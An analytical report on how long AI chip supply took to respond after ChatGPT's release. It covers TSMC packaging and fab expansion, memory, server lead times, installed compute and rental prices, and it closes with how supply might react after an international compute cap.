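January 2026, when TSMC set its new budget, is a better date for a large response to AI. The budget was 27 to 37% above its 2025 spending, although Huang had told analysts three months earlier that spending was unlikely to jump in any single year. In July, TSMC raised the budget to between 47 and 56% above 2025 spending. The January increase in total spending came about 30 months after TSMC promised to double packaging capacity.

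These budgets probably overstate how much capacity TSMC is adding. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC raised the budget in July mainly because demand was rising, and secondly because tool prices were higher. TSMC may also spend less than it planned. It kept the budget unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). To reach even the low end of the budget, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third.

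TSMC had good reasons to expand packaging first. A new logic fab would have cost far more and added to logic capacity that TSMC wasn't fully using. Customers' forecasts were also hard to trust. Even in July 2026, when TSMC was much more confident about AI, Wei said he believed each customer was being honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC was checking the progress of customers' data centres to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage.

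Waiting still left TSMC with less capacity when wafers later ran short. If it had started an extra logic fab in July 2023 and taken two to three years to build it, the fab would have opened between July 2025 and July 2026, during the shortage. But TSMC would have had to commit to the fab while it still doubted that AI demand would last.

### When logic wafers became scarce

TSMC told analysts on 16 October 2025, 34.5 months after ChatGPT's release, that its front-end capacity was very tight. The shortage probably began earlier. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) found that 3-nanometre and 4/5-nanometre processes "remained in tight supply" in the third quarter, which suggests they were already tight before July. The spare logic capacity of 2023 therefore gave way to a shortage sometime between July 2023 and mid-2025,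 roughly 8 to 31 months after ChatGPT's release.

Several kinds of demand were now competing for the same wafers. AMD and Google were moving their accelerators to 3 nanometres, which high-end phones also used. By April 2026, TSMC was using 3 nanometres for HBM base dies, the chips at the bottom of memory stacks. In July, Wei added that AI agents were increasing demand for ordinary server processors, which also use advanced processes.

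By the second quarter of 2026, the phone slump that had left room for AI in 2023 was over, so TSMC could no longer supply AI chips just by using capacity that phone companies had given up. Its quarterly revenue from smartphone chips had risen from about $5.2 billion in the second quarter of 2023 to $8.8 billion. Revenue from high-performance computing grew much faster, from $6.9 billion to $26.5 billion. These figures include price increases, so wafer production grew less than revenue.

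In October 2025 TSMC planned to use its new fabs for 2-nanometre chips and get more 3-nanometre output from existing lines. But by April 2026 it was adding three 3-nanometre fabs because of AI demand. Wei said TSMC had historically not expanded a process after it reached its planned capacity.

Packaging was still a problem despite the extra fabs. In July 2026 Wei said that the gap between demand and supply was very big, and that packaging was so tight it was limiting customers' growth. He welcomed competing packaging technology from Intel because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. That makes sense only if TSMC could make some wafers that nobody had the capacity to package, so packaging was still the tighter limit for at least some customers.

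### When new fabs will add supply

TSMC plans to start volume production at four 3-nanometre fabs in 2027 and 2028. The dates come from its April 2026 call and the October 2026 update reported by UDN.

| 3-nanometre fab | Planned start of volume production | Months after ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New fab in Tainan | First half of 2027 | 49 to 55 |
| Second fab in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 | 55 to 58 |
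| Another new fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 | 61 to 67 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 | 61 to 73 |

TSMC also expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. That will help customers who can use the newer process and may free some 3-nanometre wafers for others.

Counting from an announcement can make a fab seem quicker to build than it was, as the first Tainan fab shows. TSMC told analysts about it in April 2026 and planned to start production 9 to 15 months later. Wei said on the same call that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC had probably started the building well before it announced what the fab would make. TSMC had also already built the Arizona fab by April, and was installing its machines by October.

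TSMC was also looking for more space in its older fabs. It planned to close two that process small wafers and use the space for advanced production.

### Why estimates of fab construction differ

Published estimates for a new fab range from less than two years to more than five, mostly because they cover different stages.

| Estimate | Time | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VerWey, 2021 | About 22 months on average | Start of construction to start of production |
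| Wei, April 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Building a fab |
| Wei, April 2026, with the ramp | 3 to 5 years | Building a fab and raising output |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | 3 to 5 years | A new fab, probably including the ramp |
| Wei, July 2026 | More than 5 years | Developing the process, preparing capacity and raising output |

John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) found that 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. This fits the SIA's estimate of 18 to 24 months. The average leaves out the time spent choosing a site and getting permits before construction, and the time needed to reach full output afterwards. It also covers three decades of fabs, many of them simpler than the ones that make AI chips today.

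The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, gives three to five years. Wei's figures could explain the difference. He said TSMC needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to ramp it up, which also adds up to three to five years. His longer estimate in July, five to seven years for A14, the generation after 2 nanometres, included developing the process itself. A company adding another 3-nanometre fab has already developed the process.

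An individual fab can take much longer than the average. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 on a schedule that allowed about three and a half years, nearly twice VerWey's average. The fab was later delayed to 2025.

A new fab relieves a shortage gradually, as its output rises between the start of production and the end of the ramp. If the first new Tainan fab opens in the first half of 2027 and takes one to two years to ramp up, it will reach full output between early 2028 and mid-2029. Its first wafers will need several months of processing and packaging before they become accelerators. In April 2026 Wei expected supply to stay very tight through 2027. In July he expected demand to remain very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

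## Servers: how long buyers waited for finished machines

Most buyers can't use an accelerator until a server maker has built it into a machine, and in 2023 server makers couldn't get enough accelerators. Constellation Research's *Lead times for generative AI systems extending into 2024* quotes Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, who told analysts that a customer ordering Dell's XE9680 accelerator server that day would wait 39 weeks, until the last week of May 2024. He therefore spoke around the end of August 2023. Dell had around $2 billion of unfilled orders for the server.

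### Quoted waits for the H100

| Date | Months after ChatGPT | Who gave the figure | What it covered | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of August 2023 | 9 | Jeff Clarke, Dell | Dell's XE9680 server | 39 weeks (9 months) |
| Late 2023 | 12 to 13 | Omdia | H100 servers | 36 to 52 weeks (8 to 12 months) |
| End of 2023 | 13 | UBS, a bank | H100 accelerators | 8 to 11 months |
| February 2024 | 14 to 15 | UBS | H100 accelerators | 3 to 4 months |
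| April 2024 | 16 to 17 | Terence Liao, Dell's general manager in Taiwan | H100 accelerators | 8 to 12 weeks (2 to 3 months) |

Tom's Hardware reported Omdia's figure in its article on half a million accelerators sold, and UBS's figures in *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's supply chain has 'massive improvement' in AI GPU deliveries* dates the longer wait UBS reported to the end of 2023, and Fortune (2024) dates the UBS note to the week of 13 February. Liao's estimate comes from DIGITIMES, as reported by Klotz in *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*.

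These waits varied by buyer. Omdia found that most server accelerators went to the big cloud companies, while Dell, HPE and Lenovo couldn't get enough to fill their orders. The long waits of 2023 were therefore probably more typical of companies ordering through a server maker than of Microsoft. This had partly reversed by April 2024, when, according to Klotz, the buyers still short were large companies such as OpenAI, which needed tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A wait of 8 to 12 weeks for an ordinary order is therefore a poor guide to the wait for an order of 100,000.

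### What a lead time measures

A lead time is roughly the seller's backlog (the orders it hasn't yet delivered) divided by the number it delivers each month. If a seller has orders for 100,000 accelerators and delivers 10,000 a month, a new customer waits ten months. If the seller doubles deliveries to 20,000 a month, the wait falls to five months, and customers receive 120,000 more accelerators over the next year. The wait stays at five months if new orders also arrive at 20,000 a month. If they arrive at only 10,000 a month, the backlog shrinks, and five months later the wait is two and a half months.

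If deliveries stay at 10,000 a month but customers cancel orders for 50,000 accelerators, the wait again falls from ten months to five, without any increase in production. Resale can have the same effect if companies that already own 50,000 accelerators sell them to customers in the queue, who then cancel their orders.

The formula works for buyers who join the back of a single queue, but a seller can also serve some customers ahead of others or start production before it has orders. An accelerator takes seven to eight months to make, so Dell could quote a wait of 8 to 12 weeks in April 2024 only because Nvidia had started making those chips long before the customer ordered.

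### Why waits fell in early 2024

Nvidia was certainly delivering more chips. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 260,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2023, 422,000 in the fourth and 551,000 in the first quarter of 2024. These figures count the H200, a later version, as an H100. With Nvidia's other accelerators included, Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter is about 400,000, compared with Omdia's estimate of nearly half a million, so these numbers could easily be off by a fifth.

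How much of the fall this explains depends on when buyers faced the long waits. Deliveries more than doubled between the third quarter of 2023 and early 2024. If the wait was 8 to 11 months in that third quarter, which fits Clarke's 39 weeks, and the backlog didn't change, the wait would have dropped to about four or five months. That is most of the fall that UBS reported.

If the wait was still 8 to 11 months at the end of December, more supply can't explain the fall to 3 or 4 months. Deliveries rose only about 30% between the fourth quarter and the first, enough to cut the wait to 6 to 8 months. For the wait to fall further, to 3 or 4 months, the backlog would have had to shrink from 1.1–1.5 million H100s to 550,000–730,000, a drop of at least almost 400,000 in about six weeks. Nvidia sold roughly 260,000 in that time, so it couldn't have cleared that many orders even if no new ones had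 come in.

Sellers may have been slow to update their quotes, or Nvidia may have changed who got its chips. Clarke described Dell as "the allocatee". Dell had $2 billion of orders and a nine-month wait, which implies deliveries of about $220 million a month. Nvidia's data-centre business was selling about $4.8 billion a month that autumn, so redirecting less than 5% of its output to Dell would have doubled Dell's deliveries and halved its wait. Nvidia may not have done this, but a small change in allocation would have been enough to shorten the waits most companies saw.

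Double ordering could also have inflated the backlog. A company that needs 1,000 servers can order 1,000 from each of three makers, take whichever arrive first and cancel the rest. Until it cancels, the three makers together hold orders for 3,000 servers, and each asks Nvidia for chips to match. Once waits begin to fall, the company no longer needs the extra orders, and cancelling them makes waits fall faster. TrendForce warned of inflated orders in August 2023, but buyers rarely announce cancellations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

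The evidence for resale is better, though it includes no numbers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) relayed reports that companies had begun to resell H100s because the chips were less scarce and were expensive to maintain. If so, resale was partly a result of shorter waits and would have shortened them further. Renting also became easier because Amazon's cloud business had started to offer accelerators for short periods. Twelve companies that each need a machine for one month can share one over a year, when they might otherwise have ordered twelve.

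Tom's Hardware suggested that US export controls had left Nvidia with H100 silicon it could no longer sell to China. UBS's *What AI chip demand signals for tech exposure* (2024) noted that Nvidia had said its sales there would fall significantly. Epoch AI estimates that sales of Nvidia's two main accelerators for China fell from about 85,000 in the third quarter of 2023 to 29,000 in the fourth. That freed packaging for up to 56,000 other accelerators, equal to about a third of the increase in H100 sales that quarter. But in the next quarter Nvidia sold an estimated 139,000 H20s, its replacement for the Chinese market, so chips for China were again using a good deal of packaging capacity. The controls might have shortened waits for a few months, but they don't explain why waits kept falling into April.

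Some buyers may have delayed orders to get the H200 or Blackwell instead. This probably wasn't common in February, because customers were telling UBS that Nvidia was still raising the price of the H100, and a Mizuho analyst quoted by Fortune wrote that demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI's estimates also show sales of the H100 and H200 growing until the third quarter of 2024, though some of those sales would have filled older orders.

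Waits therefore probably fell mainly because supply grew, with changes in allocation and cancelled duplicate orders making the fall steeper. Waits shortened for most H100 buyers well before the end of 2024, when TSMC expected the packaging shortage to ease.

Some observers took the shorter waits as a warning for Nvidia. A seller with a backlog can deliver more than customers are newly ordering, but its deliveries have to fall to the level of new orders once the backlog runs out. TechSpot expected Nvidia to clear its backlog in two to three quarters and its revenue to suffer afterwards. Instead, data-centre revenue rose in every quarter of the next two years, so new orders must have grown fast enough to replace the old ones.

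### From delivery to a working cluster

Server makers that have finished accelerators may still have to wait for other parts before they can ship servers. In September 2026, Dünya's *Yapay zekâ sunucularında parça krizi büyüdü* reported that server makers were 15 to 20% short of some components.

After delivery, the buyer has to put the servers in racks, connect them to power and cooling, link them with a fast network and test the whole system. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said in 2023 that his company had to install its AI systems and get the customer to accept them, which delayed when it could book the revenue, according to Constellation Research. Nvidia can therefore record a sale months before HPE records the matching one.

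Supplying power is a large part of preparing a site for AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 AI chips and needed 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest of the system uses the remainder. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the 551,000 H100s that Nvidia sold in the first quarter of 2024 needed about 830 megawatts. To install that one quarter's sales, buyers needed sites with enough power for almost three systems the size of Colossus.

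Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's xAI (now called SpaceXAI), also gives some idea of how fast a determined owner can install machines. According to Epoch AI, it reached the computing power of 100,000 H100s on 2 September 2024 and 200,000 on 17 February 2025. xAI therefore added the second half within five and a half months of finishing the first, including any wait for chips to arrive. But it may have started preparing the power supply and network for the second half before September, so building such a cluster may take longer than this. Colossus was also a record-setting project, and ordinary buyers probably took longer per machine.

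For Nvidia's chips as a whole, Epoch AI assumes three months between sale and first operation. It calls this a loose assumption and also tested one month and six. The length of the delay matters when sales are growing quickly. If the total computing power sold doubles every seven months, 26% of it isn't yet running with a three-month delay, compared with 9% with a one-month delay and 45% with a six-month delay.

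### How fast installed computing power grew

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all installed Nvidia data-centre chips, excluding those that had probably failed, grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2024. The table shows these estimates for the last quarter of each year, converted into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| Last quarter of | Installed Nvidia computing power (H100 equivalents) | Growth over the year |
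| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 54,000 | |
| 2020 | 140,000 | 2.5 times |
| 2021 | 330,000 | 2.4 times |
| 2022 | 850,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2023 | 1.4 million | 1.7 times |
| 2024 | 3.9 million | 2.7 times |

The installed stock grew more slowly in the first full year after ChatGPT's release than in any of the three years before, even though sales rose sharply. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Nvidia sold between 71,000 and 77,000 H100 equivalents in each of the last three quarters of 2022. By the same estimates, it sold 92,000 in the first quarter of 2023, 212,000 in the second and 450,000 in the fourth, almost six times as many as a year earlier.

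The slow growth in 2023 has two likely causes. Nvidia's sales had been flat through most of 2022 while the installed stock kept growing, so even a large rise in sales added only a modest percentage to the stock at first. Machines also took three months to go from sale to use, so those Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2023, its biggest quarter up to then, only went into use in 2024.

With sales moved forward three months, the two sets of estimates match closely for 2024, when 2.54 million H100 equivalents were sold and the installed stock rose by 2.48 million. They match less well for 2023, when 720,000 were sold and the stock rose by 570,000, though failed chips could account for some of the difference. Even if the stock rose by 720,000 in 2023, it grew about 1.85 times, which is still slower than before ChatGPT.

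Growth then stayed high. The world's stock of AI computing power from all major chip designers tripled in 2025, and 2.7 times as much was installed that year as in 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity at 2.6 times in a year. These figures include Google's and Amazon's chips, while the table covers only Nvidia's, so small differences between these figures and the table mean little.

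Growth in the installed stock sped up after 2023, but only to slightly above its 2020 to 2022 pace. Keeping up that pace took far more chips, with the stock rising by about 520,000 H100 equivalents in 2022 and by 2.5 million in 2024. The jump was much clearer in new supply. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter grew at a rate of roughly six times a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

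The largest single sites may also have started growing a little faster. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024, although this is a short period with only a few record holders.

### Waits and rental prices in 2026

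Long waits had returned by November 2026. A new order for the B300, an accelerator in the Blackwell family, would take 26 to 40 weeks, according to *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Taiwan's *Commercial Times*. The wait for the GB300, which combines the accelerator with an Nvidia processor, was 14 to 26 weeks. Customers who had ordered in the previous two quarters could mostly expect delivery in the second or third quarter of 2027. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* adds that orders already under way were arriving as normal.

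The upper end of that range is almost the same as Clarke's 39 weeks in 2023. Nvidia was delivering far more by 2026, so a similar wait means a much larger backlog.

Rental prices help show whether such a backlog is real. A company can order the same server from three makers and pay for only one, but it has to pay for every hour it rents. Duplicate orders can therefore lengthen waits without making rented machines more expensive. If waits and rental prices rise together, buyers probably want more computing power than they can get.

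Rents for the H100 and the B200, another Blackwell accelerator, fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter and started to recover in April and May, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). By August the H100 cost nearly $3 an hour, up from just under $2 at the start of the year, according to Silicon Data figures in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, recorded $3.28 in early September, 22% more than a month earlier. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributed the rise to companies that couldn't get enough newer chips and rented H100s instead.

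The size of the increase is uncertain, because two articles give different figures from an analysis of Ornn's data by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and H200 rents 160%, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives 54% and 143%. The second article's figures run from 9% to 143%, the same range that Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents exceeded the level expected from normal depreciation. The second article's figures may therefore measure that gap rather than the rise in rents, so 35% is the safer figure for the H100.

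Asking prices are also higher than what customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised rate for an H100, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Still, all these measures of 2026 prices point to higher rents for a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022 and that should be getting cheaper. Nebius, which rents out accelerators, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ*. Some of the increase may come from the cost of new hardware. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell product, sold for about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, which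 links the rise to AI demand and the memory shortage. TrendForce expected that shortage to last through 2027.

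## How many months each stage took

Nvidia, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung all committed to expand within about eight months of ChatGPT's release, but the extra supply arrived at very different times. All figures in the table are months since 30 November 2022.

| Supplier | Recognition | Decision | First added output | Doubled output | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, accelerators | 0.8 to 2.8 | 5 to 8, perhaps by 3.8 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 in revenue, 8 to 11 in units | Strong for revenue, weaker for units, which are outside estimates |
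| TSMC, CoWoS packaging | 3.8 to 4.6 | 4.6 to 7.6 | By 8 on existing lines, 12 to 19 on new ones | 19 to 25 | Strong for the decision, fair for output, since TSMC publishes no wafer counts |
| SK Hynix, HBM | 2.1 to 2.5 | 4.8 to 7.8 | 16 to 19 on new lines | By 19 in sales | Fair, since higher prices raised sales too |
| Samsung, HBM | 2.5 | By 7.9 | 7.9 (first HBM3) | By 25 | Weak, since the doubling was a plan |
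| Micron, HBM | By 4 | Not established | 12 to 16 | Not established | Weak, since the output date was a forecast |
| TSMC, logic wafers | 3.8 to 4.6 | 25 to 38 for a bigger budget | By 8 in existing fabs, 49 to 55 in a new one | By 25 in AI revenue | Fair, but the new fab's date is a plan |
| Buyers, machines in use | Not applicable | Not applicable | 8 to 11 | 8 to 11 | Weak, since it assumes three months from sale to use |

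Nvidia's doubling is measured from its revenue just before ChatGPT, while the doublings of TSMC's packaging capacity and SK Hynix's sales are measured from their 2023 levels. If TSMC had less packaging capacity in late 2022 than in 2023, it reached twice the late-2022 level sooner than the table shows.

### Idle lines, existing buildings, new plants

Suppliers first used the lines they already had, which was enough to double Nvidia's revenue by month 8. Next they put new machines into existing buildings, and those machines probably started producing between months 12 and 19. New plants came last. TSMC's Chiayi packaging plant had its first output around month 43, if Taiwan's science minister was right, and SK Hynix's M15X couldn't have produced finished HBM before about month 41.

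Some of the early growth came from investments companies made before ChatGPT. On TSMC's April 2023 call, an analyst pointed out that the company had more than $40 billion of unfinished construction and equipment still being installed at the end of 2022. These investments were for many products, not just AI chips, but they meant capacity would keep growing for a while without any new investment decisions.

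Companies also changed what they planned to make at a site, so they didn't have to find a new one. TSMC said on the same call that it would use a planned fab in Kaohsiung for a more advanced process instead of 28-nanometre chips, because it was still short of advanced capacity. SK Hynix later switched M15X from storage memory to DRAM.

The suppliers decided to buy machines at about the same time, probably because they were hearing from many of the same customers. Their decisions on larger projects were much more spread out, from month 8 for TSMC's Tongluo site to month 17 for M15X and month 25 or later for TSMC's bigger capital budget. A new plant costs more than a set of machines and takes longer to pay off, so a company has to be surer that demand will last.

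Suppliers were also delayed for different reasons. Faster equipment delivery would have helped TSMC's packaging business and SK Hynix much more than Samsung, which probably lacked Nvidia's approval, or Micron, which was still developing its product.

### The longest path through the chain

Packaging seems to have been the slowest part of the chain to double. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily during 2024, it reached twice its end-2023 level between months 19 and 23, which fits the range in the table.

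Memory grew faster than packaging during 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market nearly doubled, from $2.5 billion in the first quarter to $4.9 billion in the third. Average packaging capacity grew about 1.7-fold over the same period, based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Part of the growth in HBM sales probably came from higher prices, and Epoch AI warns that its quarterly HBM estimates are quite uncertain. But SK Hynix's sales had also more than doubled by month 19, so memory probably wasn't slower than packaging.

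The number of working machines doesn't double as soon as packaging capacity does, because Epoch AI assumes about five months pass between the start of packaging and a chip's first use. On that assumption, the full response took 24 to 30 months. The next table shows one plausible timeline, in which TSMC took two months to decide and doubled its capacity by month 22.

| Lag | Months | Share of the total |
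| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition, until the phone call to TSMC | 4.6 | 17% |
| Decision | 2.0 | 7% |
| Implementation, until capacity doubled | 15.4 | 57% |
| Delivery, until the machines were running | 5.0 | 19% |
| Total | 27.0 | 100% |

Implementation took the longest. Its share of the total time ranges from about half, if TSMC decided in late July 2023 and doubled capacity by mid-2024, to two thirds, if it decided in April 2023 and needed until the end of 2024. Even if TSMC had learned of the demand and decided on the day ChatGPT was released, this path would have taken about 20 months.

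The decision lag may have been longest for logic fabs. TSMC knew about the AI demand by month 4.6 but didn't clearly raise its total budget until month 25 at the earliest, at least 20 months later. By comparison, Wei estimated that building a fab takes two to three years. Not all of the lag was avoidable, because TSMC had spare logic capacity in 2023.

TSMC's second doubling of packaging capacity was quicker than the first. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges implies that capacity reached twice its end-2023 level around August 2024 and four times that level around August 2025. The second doubling therefore took about 12 months, compared with 19 to 25 months from ChatGPT's release to the first. By October 2024 TSMC had ordered machines it wanted in 2026, according to supply-chain sources cited in TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024). A company that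 keeps ordering ahead doesn't have to repeat the recognition and decision stages before each expansion.

Once packaging capacity grew, other parts of the supply chain became limits too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that the main limits moved from packaging and data-centre power to 3-nanometre logic wafers and memory. But TSMC was still short of packaging capacity in July 2026. The next large increase in supply may therefore depend on several expansions finishing at about the same time.

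### Other starting dates

A later start affects the quick responses most. The table takes the end of the quarter in which Nvidia's revenue doubled.

| Start of the clock | Nvidia's revenue doubles | CoWoS capacity doubles | First output at Chiayi (disputed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 8 | 19 to 25 | 43 |
| Late December 2022, from Huang's "last 60 days" | 7 | 18 to 24 | 43 |
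| Surge in HBM orders, mid-February 2023 | 5.5 | 16.5 to 22.5 | 41 |
| GPT-4, mid-March 2023 | 4.5 | 15.5 to 21.5 | 40 |
| Phone call to TSMC, mid-April 2023 | 3.5 | 14.5 to 20.5 | 39 |

Counting from the phone call cuts Nvidia's time by more than half but Chiayi's by only about a tenth. Packaging capacity takes well over a year to double whichever date is used. A later start also makes implementation a larger share of the total. In the 27-month example, it accounts for 57% of the time since ChatGPT and 69% of the time since the phone call.

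Counting from early 2022, when the models behind ChatGPT finished training, would add roughly 8 to 11 months to every total, but most of that time has little to do with how fast suppliers can expand.

### Why doubled capacity doesn't end a shortage

Suppose customers want one unit a month and suppliers can make exactly that. At month 0, demand doubles to two units and stays there. Capacity stays at one unit until month 12, then rises steadily to two units at month 24.

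| Month | Demand per month | Capacity per month | Accumulated shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

The shortfall grows by one unit a month for the first year, to 12 units. In the second year the monthly gap shrinks steadily from one unit to zero, so it averages half a unit and adds another six. By month 24, suppliers are making enough to meet new demand but still owe customers 18 units, or 18 months of the original output. A new customer would wait nine months.

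Capacity has to rise above demand to clear the queue. If capacity keeps growing at the same rate, the queue disappears around month 45, but by then suppliers can make 3.7 units a month when customers want only two. If suppliers stop expanding at 2.5 units a month, the queue lasts until month 63. A company that expects demand to stay flat therefore has a reason to leave customers waiting, since the extra machines would stand idle once it had caught up.

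The example assumes that all customers keep waiting for their orders. If half of the unfilled orders disappear because customers cancel or buy something else, only nine units remain at month 24. The shortfall starts growing again, by one unit a month, if demand rises to three units in month 24.

Actual demand seems to have more than doubled, but the size of the increase is unclear. Liu said in September 2023 that CoWoS demand had tripled within a year, according to TechPowerUp (2023). If TSMC was meeting about 80% of that demand, its output would have been 2.4 times as high as a year earlier, though it had only begun to expand. Either many of its lines had been idle in 2022, or the tripled demand included requests for later delivery.

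### Why H100 waits fell while TSMC was still short

By April 2024, Dell's general manager in Taiwan was quoting a wait of only 8 to 12 weeks for an H100. But in October, according to TrendForce, TSMC said demand for CoWoS far exceeded what it could supply. On that month's call, TSMC's Wei said a key customer had described the demand as "insane".

H100 waits could be short even when TSMC lacked packaging capacity, because the wait depended on the backlog for one product, while TSMC was comparing its capacity with everything its customers wanted packaged. Suppose TSMC can package 100 wafers a month and Nvidia uses 50 of them for H100s, enough to fill new H100 orders within weeks. If customers also want 120 wafers a month for newer accelerators and for chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, TSMC is 70 wafers a month short, although H100 buyers hardly wait.

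The two statements also covered different periods. Dell was quoting wait times for chips already in production, while TSMC was planning capacity for products its customers would sell in 2025.

TSMC's revenue forecast is evidence against the possibility that the waits fell because buyers were losing interest in AI chips. In October 2024, Wei forecast that revenue from AI server processors would more than triple that year, to a mid-teens percentage of TSMC's total, according to the remarks posted under *TSMC Reports Third Quarter EPS of NT$12.54* (Nenni, 2024).

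### Three answers to "how long did it take?"

AI chip supply first rose within 5 to 8 months of the demand jump, judging by Nvidia's sales. The first increase from new packaging lines took 12 to 19 months.

Nvidia's revenue doubled within 8 months, and its unit sales probably doubled within 11. TSMC's packaging capacity took 19 to 25 months to double. Nvidia's figures are better for judging how soon buyers could get more accelerators, and TSMC's for judging how fast the industry could expand once it had used up its idle lines.

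Supply caught up with ordinary H100 orders after roughly 16 months, but it still hadn't met total demand by July 2026, more than 43 months after ChatGPT's release. As in 2023, TSMC kept expecting the shortage to ease in about a year and a half. In July 2024 Wei said supply would stay very tight "all the way through probably 2025" and hoped it would ease in 2026, at least 17 months later, according to Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2*. In April 2026 he estimated that relief was still at least 20 months away.

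### Other analysts' estimates

Other analysts have mostly forecast or assumed a response time, and they define it differently. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 26 July 2023) predicted that the shortage of AI chips would last through the second quarter of 2024, or until month 19. This was a good forecast for ordinary H100 orders, which suppliers were filling within a few months by then, but it was far too optimistic for AI chips in general.

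*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the supply of computing hardware takes two years to adjust, with a range of one to four years. Two years is close to the 19 to 25 months TSMC needed to double its packaging capacity. The paper's explanation, that companies can substantially expand fab capacity in just under two years, fits the evidence less well. Wei estimates that construction alone takes longer, and the first new 3-nanometre fab is due in month 49 at the earliest, which is closer to the model's four-year upper limit.

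*GATE* also assumes that suppliers can expand faster by paying more, but that the cost rises steeply with speed. It uses an exponent of 4 for computing hardware and 2 for ordinary capital. If the extra cost is proportional to the speed of expansion raised to that exponent, doubling the speed multiplies the extra cost by 16 for computing hardware and by 4 for ordinary capital. The years after ChatGPT are broadly consistent with this. Nvidia had plenty of money and a strong reason to hurry its suppliers, but packaging capacity still took more than a year and a half to double.

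*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that chip capacity takes years to expand, using the example of the shortage that began in 2020 and hit carmakers especially hard. It cites a report that Intel's chief executive expected the shortage to last into 2024, about four years after it began. That estimate covers the time supply takes to meet demand, so it is comparable to the 43 months or more of the AI chip shortage rather than the 19 to 25 months it took to double packaging capacity. The carmakers' shortage is only a rough guide because cars mostly use older and simpler chips, but it began when demand recovered faster than expected after a slump, much as demand for AI chips did in 2023.

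## Reaction time after a compute cap ends

How fast chip supply could grow after a compute cap depends on what the cap restricted and what happened to chip factories while it lasted. If the factories kept running, the situation when the cap ended would be much like 2023. The 2023 record would be much less useful for predicting how supply would respond if the cap had closed them.

### What the proposals would restrict

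Some proposals focus on limiting training, which would not by itself close any chip factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls to prevent training runs above a certain size. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also assumes a ceiling on training, which governments would raise in steps once they met agreed conditions.

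*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much broader draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers AI far smarter than humans an extinction risk. The treaty covers AI training and the ownership and production of chips. It measures training in FLOP, the basic calculations that chips perform.

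| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP, needs approval above 10²² |
| Further training of an older model | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Owning chips | Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s must sit in declared, monitored sites |
| Making AI chips | Allowed in factories that inspectors can monitor, with an optional limit on yearly output |
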